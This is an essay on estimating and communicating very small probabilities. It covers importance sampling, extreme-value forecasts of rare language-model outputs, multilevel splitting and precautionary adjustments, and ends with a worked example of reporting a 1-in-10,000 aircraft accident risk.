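Suppose the original model produces the event once in 10,000 outputs and the modified model once in ten. In 500 outputs from the modified model, the event appears about 50 times. If each of those 50 outputs is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, the weights vary between outputs, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. If the modified model almost never produces some version of the event, the estimate will usually be too low.

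Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. The match is most convincing for more common events. They compared their results with counts from 10,000 outputs, which are too noisy to confirm an estimate of 1 in 10,000 because a count at that rate has a 37% chance of being zero.

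The result also applies only to one exact wording of a query. Ordinary rewording changed some rates by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is a poor predictor of what a million users will see.

### Extrapolating from the largest values

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a rare event for each query in a test set, then study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

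They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with at least that score. Extending the line predicts the probability for the worst query in a larger set. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. On the extended line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore have a probability of about 1.7%.

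In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

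The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A developer who most wants to avoid underestimating a risk would prefer the first method. Jones and colleagues note that chance can affect the line because it is based on only ten values, and the forecast assumes that future queries resemble the test queries.

### Multilevel splitting

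Multilevel splitting applies the idea of conditional steps, but measures each step instead of asking for it. It needs a score that shows how close an output came to the event. Researchers generate a set of cases, keep the tenth with the highest scores, create new cases similar to those, and repeat until some of them reach the event. If it takes three rounds to get there, and 20 of the 100 cases in the final set show the event, the estimated probability is

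0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000, from about 400 cases. Direct sampling would need about 15,000 to have a good chance of seeing the event even once.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer. Some estimates took only 200 queries, and none required access to the models' internals. The researchers generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure, so the rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would get such answers. The rates changed considerably when the procedure changed.

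Parulekar and Liu used splitting to estimate the rates of much rarer outputs, down to 1 in a billion, by working with the internal activity of small models. Their comparison shows that measurement can produce the same two errors as asking for an estimate. One kind of importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned zero. Another method recombined pieces of observed activity to create many artificial examples, and tended to overestimate. Splitting had less bias, but its accuracy depended on how well a simplified statistical description fit the models' activity.

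The method works well for long answers because length increases gradually, so an answer of 5,000 words is a near miss for one of 10,000. It works less well for events without near misses. All these methods measure only what a model writes. Estimating the chance that an output then causes harm usually requires judgment again.

### The case for a coarse answer

A figure such as 0.0137% implies that someone can tell it from 0.0138%, which nobody can do for a risk with no past cases. A precise number may also hide whether it came from a careful calculation or a guess. Van der Gaag's cancer specialists said that the less certain they were about a probability, the more they thought in words, so making them choose a number removed that sign of doubt.

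Readers may then trust the number too much. An advocate who claims a 0.001% chance of saving a billion lives is claiming to save 10,000 lives on average, and the probability could be a thousand times too high without anyone being able to prove it. "We can't rule it out" is less informative, but it gives readers no probability to multiply by the billion lives.

The evidence on trust is limited. In the COVID-19 study, most people wanted their risk as a precise number rather than a category such as "low". Some interviewees thought the range printed around the number was unnecessary, possibly because they already assumed the number was uncertain. This suggests that readers may ignore such ranges.

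An interval can still be the most truthful answer. If an analyst puts the chance of a $10 million accident between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is between $200 and $5,000. That range is enough for a manager to buy a safeguard that costs $100 and reject one that costs $10,000.

For a safeguard that costs $1,200, he needs a single number, and the middle of the interval may be the wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, the middle is 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of $1,000. But if the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval on that scale, the average probability is

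(0.0005 − 0.00002) / ln(0.0005 / 0.00002) ≈ 0.00015

or 1 in 6,700, and the expected loss is about $1,490. The safeguard is worth buying after all. An analyst who gives only the interval leaves this calculation to the reader, who will probably get it wrong.

These arguments are good reasons to use fewer digits, but they do not justify a floor of 1%. "About 1 in 10,000" has a single significant digit and gives only the rough size of the risk. Rounding it up to 1% out of modesty changes the claim, because it makes the stated risk 100 times larger.

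### Should we read 0.000001% as 0.001%?

A stronger argument for caution is that forecasters may be unable to judge even the rough size of a very small risk. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* attributes this argument to some advocates of the precautionary principle, the view that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. These advocates argue that if nobody knows whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat a 0.000001% forecast of a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. For an event that would kill a billion people, this raises the expected deaths from 10 to 10,000.

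The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the premise can be tested. It planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about such small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the answer. Until someone publishes a clear result for probabilities this small, the premise could be true.

Pinsent questioned the direction of the error. He thinks people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything so unlikely and 0.001% already sounds like almost nothing. A few forecasters who go too low would not matter much if the group reports its median. He offered this as a hunch, but it fits the institute's summary of the psychology that people tend to ignore tiny risks until asked about them and then overestimate them. It fits less well with the respondents who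 simply picked the lowest number on a list.

Even if large errors are common, the argument goes too far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 0.001% and a 90% chance that the forecast of 0.000001% is right. The overall probability is

0.1 × 0.001% + 0.9 × 0.000001% ≈ 0.0001%

This is a hundred times the forecast, so doubt about a forecaster's skill is a reason to raise a very small number. But it is only a tenth of the precautionary figure, which would be right only if the forecast were certain to be wrong.

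Karger and colleagues accept that underestimating an extinction risk may be worse than overestimating it, but they think forecasters should still report what they believe and let policymakers decide how much extra weight to give to a catastrophe. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should explain why small risks matter instead of inflating the forecast. This seems right, partly because adjustments made at both stages multiply. If the forecaster raises a number a thousandfold and the policymaker, unaware of this, does so again, the result is a million times too high.

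The precautionary rule also makes it harder to set priorities. It works as a floor of 0.001%, so two dangers below that level would get the same attention even if one were 1,000 times more likely than the other. Karger and colleagues point out that protection against extreme risks is very expensive, so a government has to choose which ones to tackle first, and it needs estimates that differ to make that choice.

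### A report of a 1-in-10,000 risk

Suppose a certain type of aircraft has had 4 accidents in 40,000 charter flights. The observed rate is 1 in 10,000. Small counts vary a lot by chance, and the standard 95% interval for a count of 4 runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing both by 40,000 gives a range from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 3,900. An analyst, or a language model with access to the same records, could write:

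> The chance that this flight ends in an accident is about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 3,900. This estimate comes from 4 accidents in 40,000 charter flights with this type of aircraft over the past ten years. It does not account for today's weather or crew. For the operator's older aircraft, the chance is about 1 in 2,500.

The report gives the probability in two formats because some readers misread "1 in X" and others lose track of the zeros in a percentage. It compares the risk with that of another flight the passenger might take, which is more useful here than the odds of being struck by lightning or dealt a royal flush. The last two sentences help readers judge how much to trust the number.

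Even if the 40,000 flights had included no accidents, the analyst would be wrong to report "0%". By the same 3/n rule, the record would rule out only rates above about 1 in 13,000, and she should say so. If there were no flight records, she could still give a number and a range, but she would have to state the basis as "the judgment of three engineers" and list their separate estimates.
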